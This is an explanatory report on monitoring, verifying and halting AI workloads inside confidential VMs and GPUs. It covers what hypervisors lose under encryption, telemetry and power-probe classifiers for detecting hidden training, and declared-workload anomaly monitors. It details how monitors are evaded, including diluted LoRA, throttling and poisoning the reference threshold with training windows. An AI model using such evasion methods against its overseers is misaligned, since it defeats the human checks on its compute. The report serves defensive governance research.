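# Monitoring and halting AI workloads that their supervisor cannot inspect

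## What can a supervisor still see and do when a workload is encrypted?

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but once a program loads the data, both are readable in memory. Chips made for confidential computing keep the data encrypted or isolated while the program runs, so even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE). A virtual machine is a computer created in software that shares a physical machine with others, and when the TEE encloses a whole one, they call it a confidential virtual machine. The large cloud companies all sell confidential virtual machines, and some AI companies now run large models in them. Whoever is responsible for the physical machine can still shut down such a workload but cannot see inside it.

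Suppose a cloud company rents out a server with eight GPUs, the processors on which most large AI models run. A customer loads a language model into a confidential virtual machine on that server and tells the company that it is running a chat service. Overnight, network traffic falls to almost nothing, as expected while users sleep, but the GPUs draw close to full power until morning. The cause could be harmless, such as a backlog of documents to summarise or a stuck process, or it could be worrying, such as a training run that the customer never mentioned. The company's hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and shares processors, memory and devices among them. In this example it is also the supervisor, the system that watches a workload and can restrict or stop it. The virtual machine is the hypervisor's guest, the customer is the workload owner, and the cloud company is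 the platform operator.

A cloud company can inspect the memory of an ordinary virtual machine from outside. Google Cloud describes a service in its hypervisor that scans a running machine's memory for signatures of known cryptocurrency miners, right after the machine starts and every 30 minutes thereafter, without pausing it. The service also checks the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, for signs of tampering. The customer installs nothing, and malware inside the machine has little chance to interfere. But the service does not support confidential virtual machines, because it cannot scan their encrypted memory.

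### What the hypervisor loses and what it keeps

With an ordinary guest, a hypervisor can read and write any region of the machine's memory and choose which physical memory backs each address the guest uses. It can also intercept and inject interrupts, control the guest's devices, and pause, copy or move the guest. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's version of the confidential virtual machine, lists these powers. AMD designed SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) on the assumption that the hypervisor is hostile.

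The supervisor first loses the ability to read the workload's memory. A small separate processor on the AMD chip generates a key for each guest and passes it to the memory controller over a connection the hypervisor cannot reach. Data is readable inside the chip and is encrypted before it leaves.

A guest runs in short stretches. The hypervisor starts it with an instruction, and it runs until it needs outside help, such as with a request to a device or a missing page of memory. The hardware then saves the guest's registers, which hold the processor's immediate working values, records a code for the reason it stopped, and returns control to the hypervisor. On an ordinary machine the hypervisor can read the saved registers, but under SEV-SNP the hardware encrypts them, and the hypervisor gets the exit code plus whatever the guest has placed on a page that both share.

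The hypervisor also can no longer interfere with a guest unnoticed. A table in memory records which guest owns each physical page and the address at which the page should appear. When the hypervisor assigns a page, the hardware marks it as unaccepted until the guest accepts it. If the hypervisor later swaps in a different page at the same address, that page is unaccepted, so the guest's next read triggers a fault, and the guest should then terminate. A supervisor therefore cannot slip a monitoring program into a running guest from outside and needs the owner's agreement to have one there.

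Intel's counterpart is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which gives each protected guest its own memory key and isolates it from the host's operating system and hypervisor. Asad and colleagues consider the manufacturers' designs similar in structure, differing mostly in naming and firmware interface. For a supervisor, the two technologies are nearly equivalent.

GPUs needed their own protection because a host can normally read a GPU's registers and memory directly over PCIe, the connection between the main processor and its cards. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (the B200 and B300). In this mode, the GPU's memory stays unencrypted, but a firewall blocks the host from accessing it. Data travels between the guest and the GPU in encrypted form, through a shared staging area.

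In confidential mode, the H100's firewall hides nearly all the register values that a host could otherwise read. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, acted as the host and read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register space in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. With confidential mode on, 99.78 per cent of the reads returned zero. Only 1,042 fields, or 0.02 per cent, still returned a value, compared with 7.94 per cent in ordinary mode. NVIDIA does not document what those registers hold, so it is unclear whether any of them would help a supervisor.

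The supervisor also loses the ability to debug the workload, because TEEs disable breakpoints, traces and counters, which could all be used to watch the execution. NVIDIA describes a developer mode for the H100, selected by the hypervisor host, that turns the performance counters back on and the protections off. This mode is little help in inspecting a protected workload. Gu and colleagues report that the setting takes effect only after the GPU is reset, and a secure reset deletes the keys and wipes the memory before anyone outside can read it. The developer mode also shows up in the GPU's attestation, a hardware-signed record of which software was loaded and in what configuration, so an owner who checks the attestation would notice the change.

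None of these designs takes away the platform operator's control over resources. Asad and colleagues write that availability "cannot be enforced against an adversary who controls the power switch". NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the operator can power the machine off, block its network or refuse to launch the guest. On the newest multi-GPU servers, the operator can also control how the GPUs are connected. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested a B300 server on which the host still runs the switching fabric that links the GPUs and divides them into groups of one, two, four or eight. A tenant could not verify the software that controlled the fabric, or how it had set the routes.

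| Can the hypervisor... | Ordinary guest | Guest under SEV-SNP or TDX | GPU in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| read memory? | Yes | No | No; only the encrypted staging area |
| read registers? | Yes | No; exit codes only | 0.02% of fields still return values (H100) |
| alter contents unnoticed? | Yes | No; the hardware raises a fault | No, though some queue data is open to changes (H100) |
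| debug, trace or count events? | Yes | No; older AMD chips leak some counter readings | Only in developer mode |
| decide when the workload runs? | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, because the guest's processors feed the GPU its commands |
| allocate memory? | Yes | Yes, but the guest must accept each page | No; it assigns whole GPUs |
| control devices and network? | Yes | Yes | Yes; it can detach or reassign the GPU |
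| cut the power or end the workload? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table leaves out information that leaks unintentionally. Gu and colleagues intercepted the calls that the guest's GPU driver makes to the GPU's control processor and found that NVIDIA encrypts the commands but leaves most of the bookkeeping around them unencrypted. A host can follow the status of these calls and may also be able to tell large memory transfers from small ones by how long they take. On AMD chips, a hypervisor could once infer patterns in a guest's data by watching how the ciphertext changed.

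A supervisor probably shouldn't rely on such leaks, because the workload owner sees them as security flaws. Gu and colleagues reported theirs to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping too, and AMD's current chips can already hide the ciphertext and shield the performance counters. The GPU findings also come from a single H100 with drivers that are no longer recent, and Blackwell may behave differently. The exit codes, the allocations and the power switch are more reliable, because a hypervisor cannot do its job without them.

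In the overnight case, the company knows how much memory it has allotted to the guest and how many bytes went in and out, and it has the exit codes and power readings. It can throttle the guest, cut it off from the network or end it, but it cannot find out by inspecting it whether the GPUs were used to summarise documents or train a model.

### Why owners want the protection, and what it costs

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes what three parties want from a hosted AI service. The model owner wants to protect the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy could run the model. Users want to keep their prompts and the answers private. Neither wants to have to trust the company that owns the servers, and that company would like to be able to promise that it cannot look at the weights or the users'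 data. For the most dangerous models, the motive goes beyond protecting trade secrets. The paper cites a report by the research institute RAND that strongly recommends confidential computing wherever a model's weights need protection against state-backed thieves.

AI agents, which use outside tools to carry out tasks in many steps, make confidential computing more important because they hold passwords and long histories of private conversation. Without it, a cloud operator with access to the hypervisor could read all of this. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT managers in which 18 per cent of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57 per cent were trying it out. Confidential computing also shields hostile code from inspection.

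Speed is now a much weaker argument against encrypting workloads that serve models than it used to be. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode a B300 multiplies matrices, the bulk of a language model's work, at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The losses occur in transfers between the guest and the GPU. Each transfer has to pass through the encrypted staging area, transfers that would normally overlap have to wait for one another, and the rate for a single program context drops from about 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. This greatly slows serving software that makes frequent, small transfers. Yin and Wang measured a throughput loss of 13 to 27 per cent with an ordinary set-up, and turning off one scheduling option recovered 57 per cent of the loss in their main test.

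Encryption slows tuned software much less. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured serving on B200s, against 30 to 40 per cent for the same kind of work on stock software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent on a B300 server with a model of 397 billion parameters, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the prompts. But Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that the delay between words more than doubled when untuned software served only a few users at once.

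Encryption slows training more, but measurements of the slowdown vary. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 13 per cent loss of speed on eight B200s. Verma and Drean fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on eight B300s and measured a loss of 21 per cent when they updated all the weights, and nearly 30 per cent when they updated only a small added set. The gap between the two teams' results is hard to interpret because they used different models and training software, and Verma and Drean made only one run per setting.

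All these figures come from companies with an interest in confidential computing, so the lowest ones are best treated as what an expert can achieve. They do agree that crossings cause most of the overhead and arithmetic adds very little. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises near-native speed for entire racks of its newer Rubin generation, though a product page is weaker evidence than a benchmark. As overhead falls, a platform operator should expect more of its tenants to ask for protection, at least for serving. Asad and Grunseid also found that encryption did not raise the energy draw, so the supervisor's power meter in the overnight case was measuring the workload itself and hardly any overhead from hiding it.

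### Homomorphic encryption

There is another way to compute on data that the host cannot read, and it leaves the supervisor in a different position. With homomorphic encryption, the data owner encrypts an input *x* and sends only the ciphertext. The host carries out a program *f* on that ciphertext, step by step and without any key, and sends back a result that only the owner can decrypt. In symbols:

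Dec(Eval(*f*, Enc(*x*))) = *f*(*x*)

Here Enc and Dec are encryption and decryption, and Eval is the host's computation on the ciphertext. The host must know *f* because it performs every step of it. For example, it might know that it is running a classifier for medical scans without learning whose scan it was or what the result was. A confidential virtual machine can hide both *f* and *x*, so a supervisor concerned with the kind of work being done would much prefer homomorphic encryption. However, if the owner also encrypts the model's weights, the host knows the structure of the calculation but little about what the model has learned to do.

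The trust differs as well. Homomorphic encryption rests on mathematics, whereas the owner of a confidential virtual machine has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Such cryptographic methods are hardly an option for large models yet. Forough and colleagues put their overhead at 100 to 10,000 times, so a reply that normally takes one second would take between 100 seconds and nearly three hours. In mid-2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also judged the technique too immature for AI services. Anyone who wants to hide a large model's workload from the host today will use a TEE, and the supervisor will not know what program is running.

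### Who supervises whom

In the overnight case, the supervisor belongs to the platform operator, and the tenant is under suspicion. The operator can trust its own instruments because it installed the power meters, its hypervisor recorded the exit codes, and its switches counted the bytes. It should doubt anything that comes from inside the guest, such as the contents of the shared page or the tenant's description of the job. It can also act immediately on what it finds, because it holds every power in the table.

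A verifier is a party outside the data centre that checks claims about a workload, such as a customer, an auditor or an inspector under an international treaty. The verifier may want to know whether the platform operator is running what it says it is running, in which case the operator is the party that might lie. The operator also controls the hypervisor, the meters and the logs. A record of full power and little traffic is good evidence to the cloud company, but the verifier has only the company's word for it unless it has its own meter on the cable or a hardware signature that the operator cannot forge. The verifier also cannot cut the power. Where an AI developer owns its data centre, the workload owner and the platform operator are the same company, so neither has a reason to report the other.

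Signatures from the hardware are also weaker evidence in this setting than in the cloud. SEV-SNP is designed to protect a workload from the hypervisor's operator, but it relies on whoever houses the machine not to attack the chip physically. In a cloud, the same company usually fills both roles. Asad and colleagues point to recent practical attacks on current TEEs by people with physical access. A tenant may reasonably doubt that a large cloud company would tamper with the circuits of its own servers to read one customer's prompts, but a treaty inspector cannot assume the same of a government with a data centre full of such machines.

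Even in the ordinary cloud, the separation between provider and customer is less clear than in theory. In *SoK*, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) examined the confidential virtual machines of the major cloud providers and found that every provider kept control over critical parts of the software that customers have to trust. Some also intervened in the attestation process. A verifier who gets an attestation through the provider may therefore be relying on the party it is trying to check.

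## Can power draw and telemetry reveal what a workload is doing?

In the overnight case, the cloud company wants to know whether its tenant is summarising documents or training a model. Both keep the GPUs busy, but they load the chips differently, and some of that difference shows in the power draw, which encryption does not hide. Two research teams have built classifiers that use only physical readings to separate training from other work. In the teams' own tests, the classifiers are right about 97 or 98 per cent of the time. They do worse when somebody disguises the training, and neither team reports testing a GPU in confidential mode.

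### Why training leaves a different trace

A language model answers a request, a process called inference, in two stages. During prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens (word fragments) together, and its arithmetic speed limits the pace. During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. Each step needs little arithmetic but fetches a lot of data from memory, so memory speed limits the pace and the GPU draws less power than during prefill.

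Training starts with the same forward pass through the model and adds two steps. In the backward pass, the GPU works out how each weight should change to reduce the model's error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the optimiser update, it changes the weights. If the forward pass costs *F* operations per token, then, leaving aside the update:

Inference: *F*
Training: *F* + 2*F* = 3*F*

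Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that any workload that updates the weights must use about three times as much energy per token as inference. That seems right, but a supervisor outside an encrypted guest doesn't know how many tokens the guest has processed. Three million tokens of inference use about as much energy as one million of training, so the supervisor also needs to know how power draw varies over time.

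The optimiser update is the most recognisable part of that pattern. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current a GPU drew and found a brief, deep dip at each update. They attribute the dip to memory speed, which limits how fast the arithmetic units can work while the weights change.

When many GPUs train a model together, their power draw rises and falls about once a second, because they all compute, then exchange results, then compute again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) contrasts this with the software that serves models to users, which adds and removes requests at every step and so has no steady rhythm.

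A single snapshot of the load would not be enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari compared the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in training with the ratio in 286 deliberately difficult configurations of non-training work on an H100. In 101 of them (35.3 per cent), the ratio fell within the training range, and prefill at 32-bit precision matched training almost exactly. Summarising a backlog of documents, the innocent explanation for the busy night, is mostly prefill, so it is one of the hardest workloads to tell from training.

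### Readings from the GPU

NVIDIA's software library NVML (NVIDIA Management Library) provides readings of a GPU's condition, known as telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these readings, taken once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data rate in each direction over PCIe. The readings describe the GPU's activity but not the content of the workload, and collecting them does not measurably slow the workload.

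The pair recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They condensed each 30-second stretch into 166 numbers, such as averages, spreads and measures of how regularly a reading repeats. A random forest, which here combined the votes of 400 decision trees, then classified each stretch as training or not.

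The forest was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed 1.1 per cent of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else, so checking 1,000 GPUs once when none was training would flag about 31. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as 30. The forest was more than 99 per cent accurate on each GPU model when it had learned from the other eight. But a forest that had learned only from a consumer card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre GPUs.

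Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they disguised training as something else and retrained the classifier on the disguises. This produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would perform on a new family, they trained it without each family in turn and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 95.2 per cent for disguises designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2 per cent when they also included disguises designed with that knowledge.

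Detection fell below the average when the person disguising the training knew how the classifier worked, to 87.4 per cent for full training and 42.6 per cent for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. After the classifier was trained on examples of these disguises, it detected all of them. A supervisor therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret and to retrain it often. Secrecy is awkward under an international agreement, because the inspected side will probably want to know how the inspectors reach their verdicts.

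Training across several GPUs was much harder to hide. The detection rate was at least 99.6 per cent for every disguise tested, which is encouraging because training a large model takes many GPUs. But the tests stopped at eight GPUs in one server and left out inference for many users at once, which is what the tenant in the overnight case says it is running. The 3.06 per cent figure could be quite different for a real cloud company's customers.

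### Readings from the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current supplied to one H200 without using any data from the GPU itself. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a current, around its supply cables and recorded about ten million readings a second. Their 930 five-second traces covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest classified the traces as training, inference or non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data.

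They also recorded 680 traces of training under four disguises. The table gives the share of these traces that the forest detected, as 95 per cent intervals across the 17 models.

| Disguise | Forest trained on ordinary work only | Forest also trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser update split up | 100% | 100% |
| Training throttled | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training diluted with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
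| LoRA diluted with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

Diluted LoRA is again the hardest to detect. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect the dip of an optimiser update, and detection rose to 98–100 per cent. They set the rule so that it caused no false alarms on their own recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had held back. The disguises also made training 28 to 69 per cent slower than ordinary full fine-tuning on the four models for which they give figures.

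In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) independently tested the two published forests on new recordings from an H200. The forest trained on the disguises detected all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but it also labelled every stretch of permitted prefill as training. The forest trained without them mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of the prefill but missed one of the three hidden runs completely.

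The forests had already been trained on prefill, because Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contained nothing else. But Kimpson's model was far smaller, with 168 million parameters, and the recording equipment was different, so either difference could explain the error. A cloud company using the stricter forest might have accused its tenant of training a model when the tenant had only spent the night generating summaries. Kimpson's alternative is to learn only what the declared work looks like and flag everything else.

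### How much detail does a monitor need?

Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because the classifier does not access the weights, data or code. However, physical readings can reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp list attacks that recovered a neural network's architecture, and even its weights, from physical emissions. In one, the attackers measured the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, much as a Rogowski coil does. Other attacks, including one that Kulp co-authored, reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model handled each token.

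Even another tenant on the same GPU can learn much about a workload. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU and automatically moves frequently used memory to the GPU. One tenant's activity delays another's memory moves, so a spy on one partition of the GPU timed its own. From these timings, the spy could identify the other tenant's language model with about 90 per cent accuracy and estimate the number of tokens processed to within 4.6 on average. NVIDIA replied that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share the NVLink connection. The researchers answer that their attack doesn't need a shared connection.

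In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) used traffic counters on the links between GPUs to recognise which of 18 applications was running. Their F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, reached 97.78 per cent. Some information also leaked between virtual machines on Google's cloud. The researchers tested much older GPUs. To reduce the leakage, they suggest limiting access to the counters and making the clock less precise.

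These attacks relied on memory timing and link counters, so they don't prove that nine readings a second apart would identify a model or the length of a prompt. But the amount of memory in use does set an upper limit on the model's size. A supervisor also has better access than a fellow tenant, and a workload owner who pays for confidentiality may reasonably ask what else the supervisor could do with its recordings.

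Keeping only one reading in 256 greatly reduces storage but probably protects little privacy, because almost all of the workload's signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second and most of it survives. When Gargiulo and Kulp did this, leaving about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent. Readings taken once a second would reveal much less, but they would also blur the optimiser's dip, which Gargiulo and Kulp's extra rule finds by averaging over 20 milliseconds. Such blurring may partly explain why Rahman and Tajdari's classifier missed diluted LoRA more often.

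A meter on the supply to a whole building would be less intrusive still, because it measures only the combined power draw of the workloads. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter and looked for the rhythm of training in its readings. Their method divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and finds the strongest rhythm that drifts only slowly from one frame to the next. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, if the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

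The limit on averaging follows from a formula. If the power rises and falls *f* times a second and the meter averages over τ seconds, the fraction of the swing that survives is

|sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ)|

If power draw rises and falls once a second, averaging over half a second keeps about 64 per cent of the swing. Averaging over a full second removes it entirely, because every reading then covers one full cycle of high and low draw. Rahman and Tajdari could use one reading a second because they had nine different measurements for each GPU, whereas a building's meter provides only one for everything in the building.

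Kimpson and colleagues tested ways of disguising training, the strongest of which hid it in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, and in small-scale tests the disguise required roughly two to nearly four times as much computation for the same result. But the power traces came from a model of a data centre. The method also detects a regular rhythm regardless of its cause, so other machinery with a similar cycle would trigger it.

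### Who controls the readings?

Whoever controls the software that collects the NVML readings can fabricate them or replay readings recorded from a harmless workload. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and list what their classifier would need in a data centre whose operator is under suspicion. The readings must come from a source the operator cannot alter, the hardware must sign them to prevent replays, and there must be proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. They consider a cloud tenant an easier case because a tenant controls neither the hypervisor nor the host's operating system.

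Confidential computing makes monitoring harder for a cloud company. NVML gets its readings from the GPU's driver, and with a confidential virtual machine, that driver runs inside the guest. The company would have to rely on software in the suspected tenant's machine to pass on the readings.

Little evidence shows which of the nine readings still work in confidential mode, and no published test seems to check them one by one. Asad and Grunseid still obtained utilisation and power figures on Blackwell GPUs, although NVIDIA disables fine-grained timers and tracing. The utilisation figures were not always reliable. After some test runs, a GPU showed 100 per cent utilisation because of leftovers from earlier programs, so Asad and Grunseid recommend restarting the machine between measurements. Reading the GPU from the host is hardly an alternative, because Gu and colleagues could still read only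 a few undocumented registers that way.

Power is the most trustworthy of the nine, because the company can check it against its own meter. Rahman and Tajdari made this comparison on a desktop computer with a smart plug. For undisguised work, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported. Some disguises also kept the main processor busy, and consumption outside the GPU rose from the usual 68–80 watts to 180–230 watts. NVML does not measure this increase, so a wall meter can expose a disguise that the GPU's own readings miss. The host may also be able to estimate PCIe traffic from what passes through the encrypted staging area. Memory use and clock speeds have no obvious outside check.

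A classifier trained on ordinary machines might misclassify confidential workloads even when the readings are accurate. The slower transfers that Yin and Wang measured in confidential mode could change the pattern of activity. A supervisor would want to retrain the classifier on confidential workloads before relying on its error rates.

An external probe avoids the forgery problem, and encryption inside the guest doesn't affect it. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a verifier can read such a probe without the platform operator's cooperation. But someone has to let the verifier into the building to install it, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would need to stay on site. Each GPU may also need its own probe, since nobody has shown that one probe can cover several.

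Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for signals that would be useful even if neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. A challenger sends the GPU a fresh random puzzle and times the answer, which arrives later if the GPU is busy with something else. The researchers tried three kinds of puzzle: a search for a rare hash value, a chain of squarings that has to run in sequence, and a large matrix multiplication. On an H100, the matrix puzzle took longer when the language model running alongside it was larger.

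Their fourth test checks the GPU's memory. The challenger stores 60 gigabytes of random data there and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a result that depends on it. The answer took more than 0.35 seconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead. A language model with 72 billion parameters took up enough GPU memory to force some of the data out, and the resulting delay revealed the model.

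The three calculations use extra power, and the hash and squaring puzzles noticeably slow the real workload. The memory test hardly affects speed, but it occupies most of an H100's memory. Monfared and colleagues do not report miss or false-alarm rates, and their tests show that a GPU is busy but not whether it is doing training or inference. An operator could perhaps answer the challenges with a spare GPU of the same model, since its answers would also pass. In a confidential virtual machine, the tenant would have to agree to run the puzzles.

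| Signal | Who could falsify or weaken it | What it requires | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine NVML readings | Whoever controls the driver: the tenant in a confidential guest, the operator in its own data centre | A protected, signed path for the readings | 98.2% accuracy on nine GPU models |
| Current probe on each GPU | Someone who can tamper with the probe | Access to the server and tamper protection | 97% accuracy on one H200 |
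| Power meter for the building | The operator, by smoothing the load with stored energy | One fast, sealed meter | At least 96% detection, in simulation |
| Timed puzzles | An operator with a spare GPU of the same model | Software on the GPU, plus computing time or memory | Clear delays, but no error rates |

### Harmful and harmless inference

Identifying a workload as training does not show whether the training is forbidden. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs include a small image classifier and light fine-tuning of existing models, which few rules would prohibit. Rules on training usually concern its size, and power draw can help set an upper limit on that. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham use the fact that every operation uses energy to calculate the most hidden computation that could have taken place, given a record of power draw. A supervisor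 might use such a limit to rule out a very large secret run even if it could not classify the work.

Classifying a workload as inference reveals even less about whether the work is acceptable. A model does much the same arithmetic whether it is writing a thousand words of travel advice or of malicious code, and none of these classifiers was built to tell the two apart. The GH200 attack inferred the model and the length of the prompt, but that information would not be enough either. Attacks that reconstruct text might be enough, but a supervisor that used them would be reading the content the tenant encrypted.

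If the cloud company's classifier labelled the workload as inference all night, and the company trusted that result, it could stop worrying about a secret training run. But it still could not tell whether the model had been summarising documents or looking for ways to break into someone else's network.

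## Can declared work be checked without reading it?

The cloud company can check whether its tenant's GPUs behave like the chat service the tenant declared, even though it cannot tell from outside whether the tenant's model is doing harm. Overnight, the GPUs were busy while almost no users were connected, which does not fit a chat service. The company can therefore ask for an explanation without first working out what the GPUs were computing.

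Under this approach, the workload owner must declare everything it runs, and any undeclared work counts as a discrepancy, even a harmless backlog of summaries. The supervisor doesn't need examples of forbidden work, unlike the training classifiers, which missed some disguises that weren't in their examples. However, an alarm shows only that something differs from the declaration, and a match doesn't prove good behaviour, because harmful inference looks much like harmless inference.

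### Learning only the permitted work

Scher and Thiergart proposed recording the signatures of permitted workloads on an operator's own chips and flagging later departures from them. Kimpson tried this using the supply current of one H200, and found no earlier test that used measurements made outside the chip.

A clamp-on probe on the GPU's auxiliary supply cable took about 200,000 readings a second for a total of 23.4 hours. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. Most of the other recordings were of training, either open or disguised. The disguises were alternating training with inference, running the two at the same time, changing the timing of the training steps and lowering the GPU's power limit.

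Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 numbers, which capture the pattern of the current but not its overall size. Kimpson then trained an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees, on windows of declared work only. Each tree uses random splits to separate the windows from one another. An unusual window takes few splits to separate, so it gets a high score.

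The threshold came from separate recordings of declared work on another day, 340 windows of decode and idling. Kimpson set it at the score that 5 per cent of those windows exceeded:

Flag window *x* if *s*(*x*) > τ, where τ is the 95th percentile of the scores in the threshold recordings

Every second, the monitor scored a window covering the latest five seconds. An alarm began when the monitor had flagged three of the last five windows, and ended after five unflagged windows in a row.

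On the test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference by alternating the two, in episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds after the first training step. The 188 include 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on. In 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one alarm. In earlier recordings, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows for every kind of disguise, although it had not been trained on any of them.

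The detection result is stronger than the false-alarm result. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came while it was idle. Decode ran for less than half an hour, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. The test day included no prefill. The monitor flagged one of 170 prefill windows, but those windows were in its training data. Nobody has therefore measured the false-alarm rate for a tenant who declares a night of summarising, which is mostly prefill.

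The gap between permitted and hidden work was also narrow. The threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score in the best-hidden run was 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, to see how much chance had affected it, the threshold rose as high as 0.641.

### Loud and silent failures

The monitor depends on its reference, which is the recordings it learns from and those that set its threshold. Kimpson spoiled the reference in several ways and found two kinds of failure. In a loud failure, the monitor raises alarms on permitted work, so the verifier notices that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and nothing alerts the verifier.

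A verifier can look for silent failures by giving the monitor a positive control, work known to be training, and checking that the monitor flags it. Here the control was training that ran openly on a GPU with no other work. The table shows the results for a complete reference and three spoiled ones.

| Monitor learned from | Threshold set with | Hidden training | Permitted work | Positive control |
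|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idling | Decode, idling | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | 100% flagged |
| Decode | Decode | All side-by-side training flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Not needed: the failure is loud |
| Decode | Decode, idling | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | 0.17% flagged |
| Decode, prefill, idling | Decode, idling and 18 windows of training | None of the best-hidden run flagged | Fewer windows flagged than before | Over 99% flagged |

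In the second row, the monitor had been given no examples of idle GPUs and classified idling as undeclared work. This made it useless, but the failure was obvious.

The third row is more dangerous. Half of the threshold windows were idle, and they scored high because the monitor had not been trained on idling. They raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786, above the scores of training workloads. A verifier could make this mistake even when the operator isn't cheating, by leaving a workload out of only one set of recordings, but the positive control reveals it immediately.

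The control does not expose the failure in the last row. An operator could cause that failure by training for a minute and a half while the verifier records the declared work. Because 5 per cent of the 358 threshold windows must score above the threshold, 18 training windows among them are enough to raise it into the range of training scores. The best-hidden run, in which training and inference shared the GPU with no limit on either, scores at the bottom of that range and falls below the new threshold. Open training scores slightly higher, so the monitor still flags it and appears to work.

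The monitor also becomes less reliable if the recordings it learns from include training. With 50 windows of training in those recordings, or 7 per cent of the total, it flagged no windows of a full fine-tuning run but still flagged every window of LoRA. A verifier whose only control was LoRA would have missed the failure. Kimpson concludes that a control must resemble the hidden work it stands for. The verifier therefore again has to guess how work might be disguised when testing the monitor, even though the monitor itself doesn't need those guesses.

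The verifier also has to make sure that nothing else runs while it records the reference, and to spread the recordings over several days. A reference from a few minutes of a single run flagged 29 per cent of decode on other days. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear warhead inspection, where inspectors compare each warhead with a template and the hard part is showing that the template is genuine. Showing that the reference is genuine is harder still with an encrypted guest, because the supervisor cannot look inside to confirm what is running during the recording. It would need an attestation, or a copy of the declared software to run on its own machine.

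### From one GPU to ten thousand

These results come from one GPU and one model thousands of times smaller than the largest models. The disguises were fixed in advance, so nobody adjusted them to get past this monitor. They did not include diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise for the earlier classifiers.

A false-alarm rate that is tolerable for one GPU becomes unmanageable for a data centre. If each of 10,000 GPUs raised one alarm in 8.8 hours, the total would be

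10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,136 alarms an hour

or about 19 a minute. The estimate rests on a single alarm from an idle GPU, so the real number could be very different. At the upper limit for decode it would be 63,000 an hour. To bring the total down to one a day, each GPU could raise no more than one false alarm in about 27 years.

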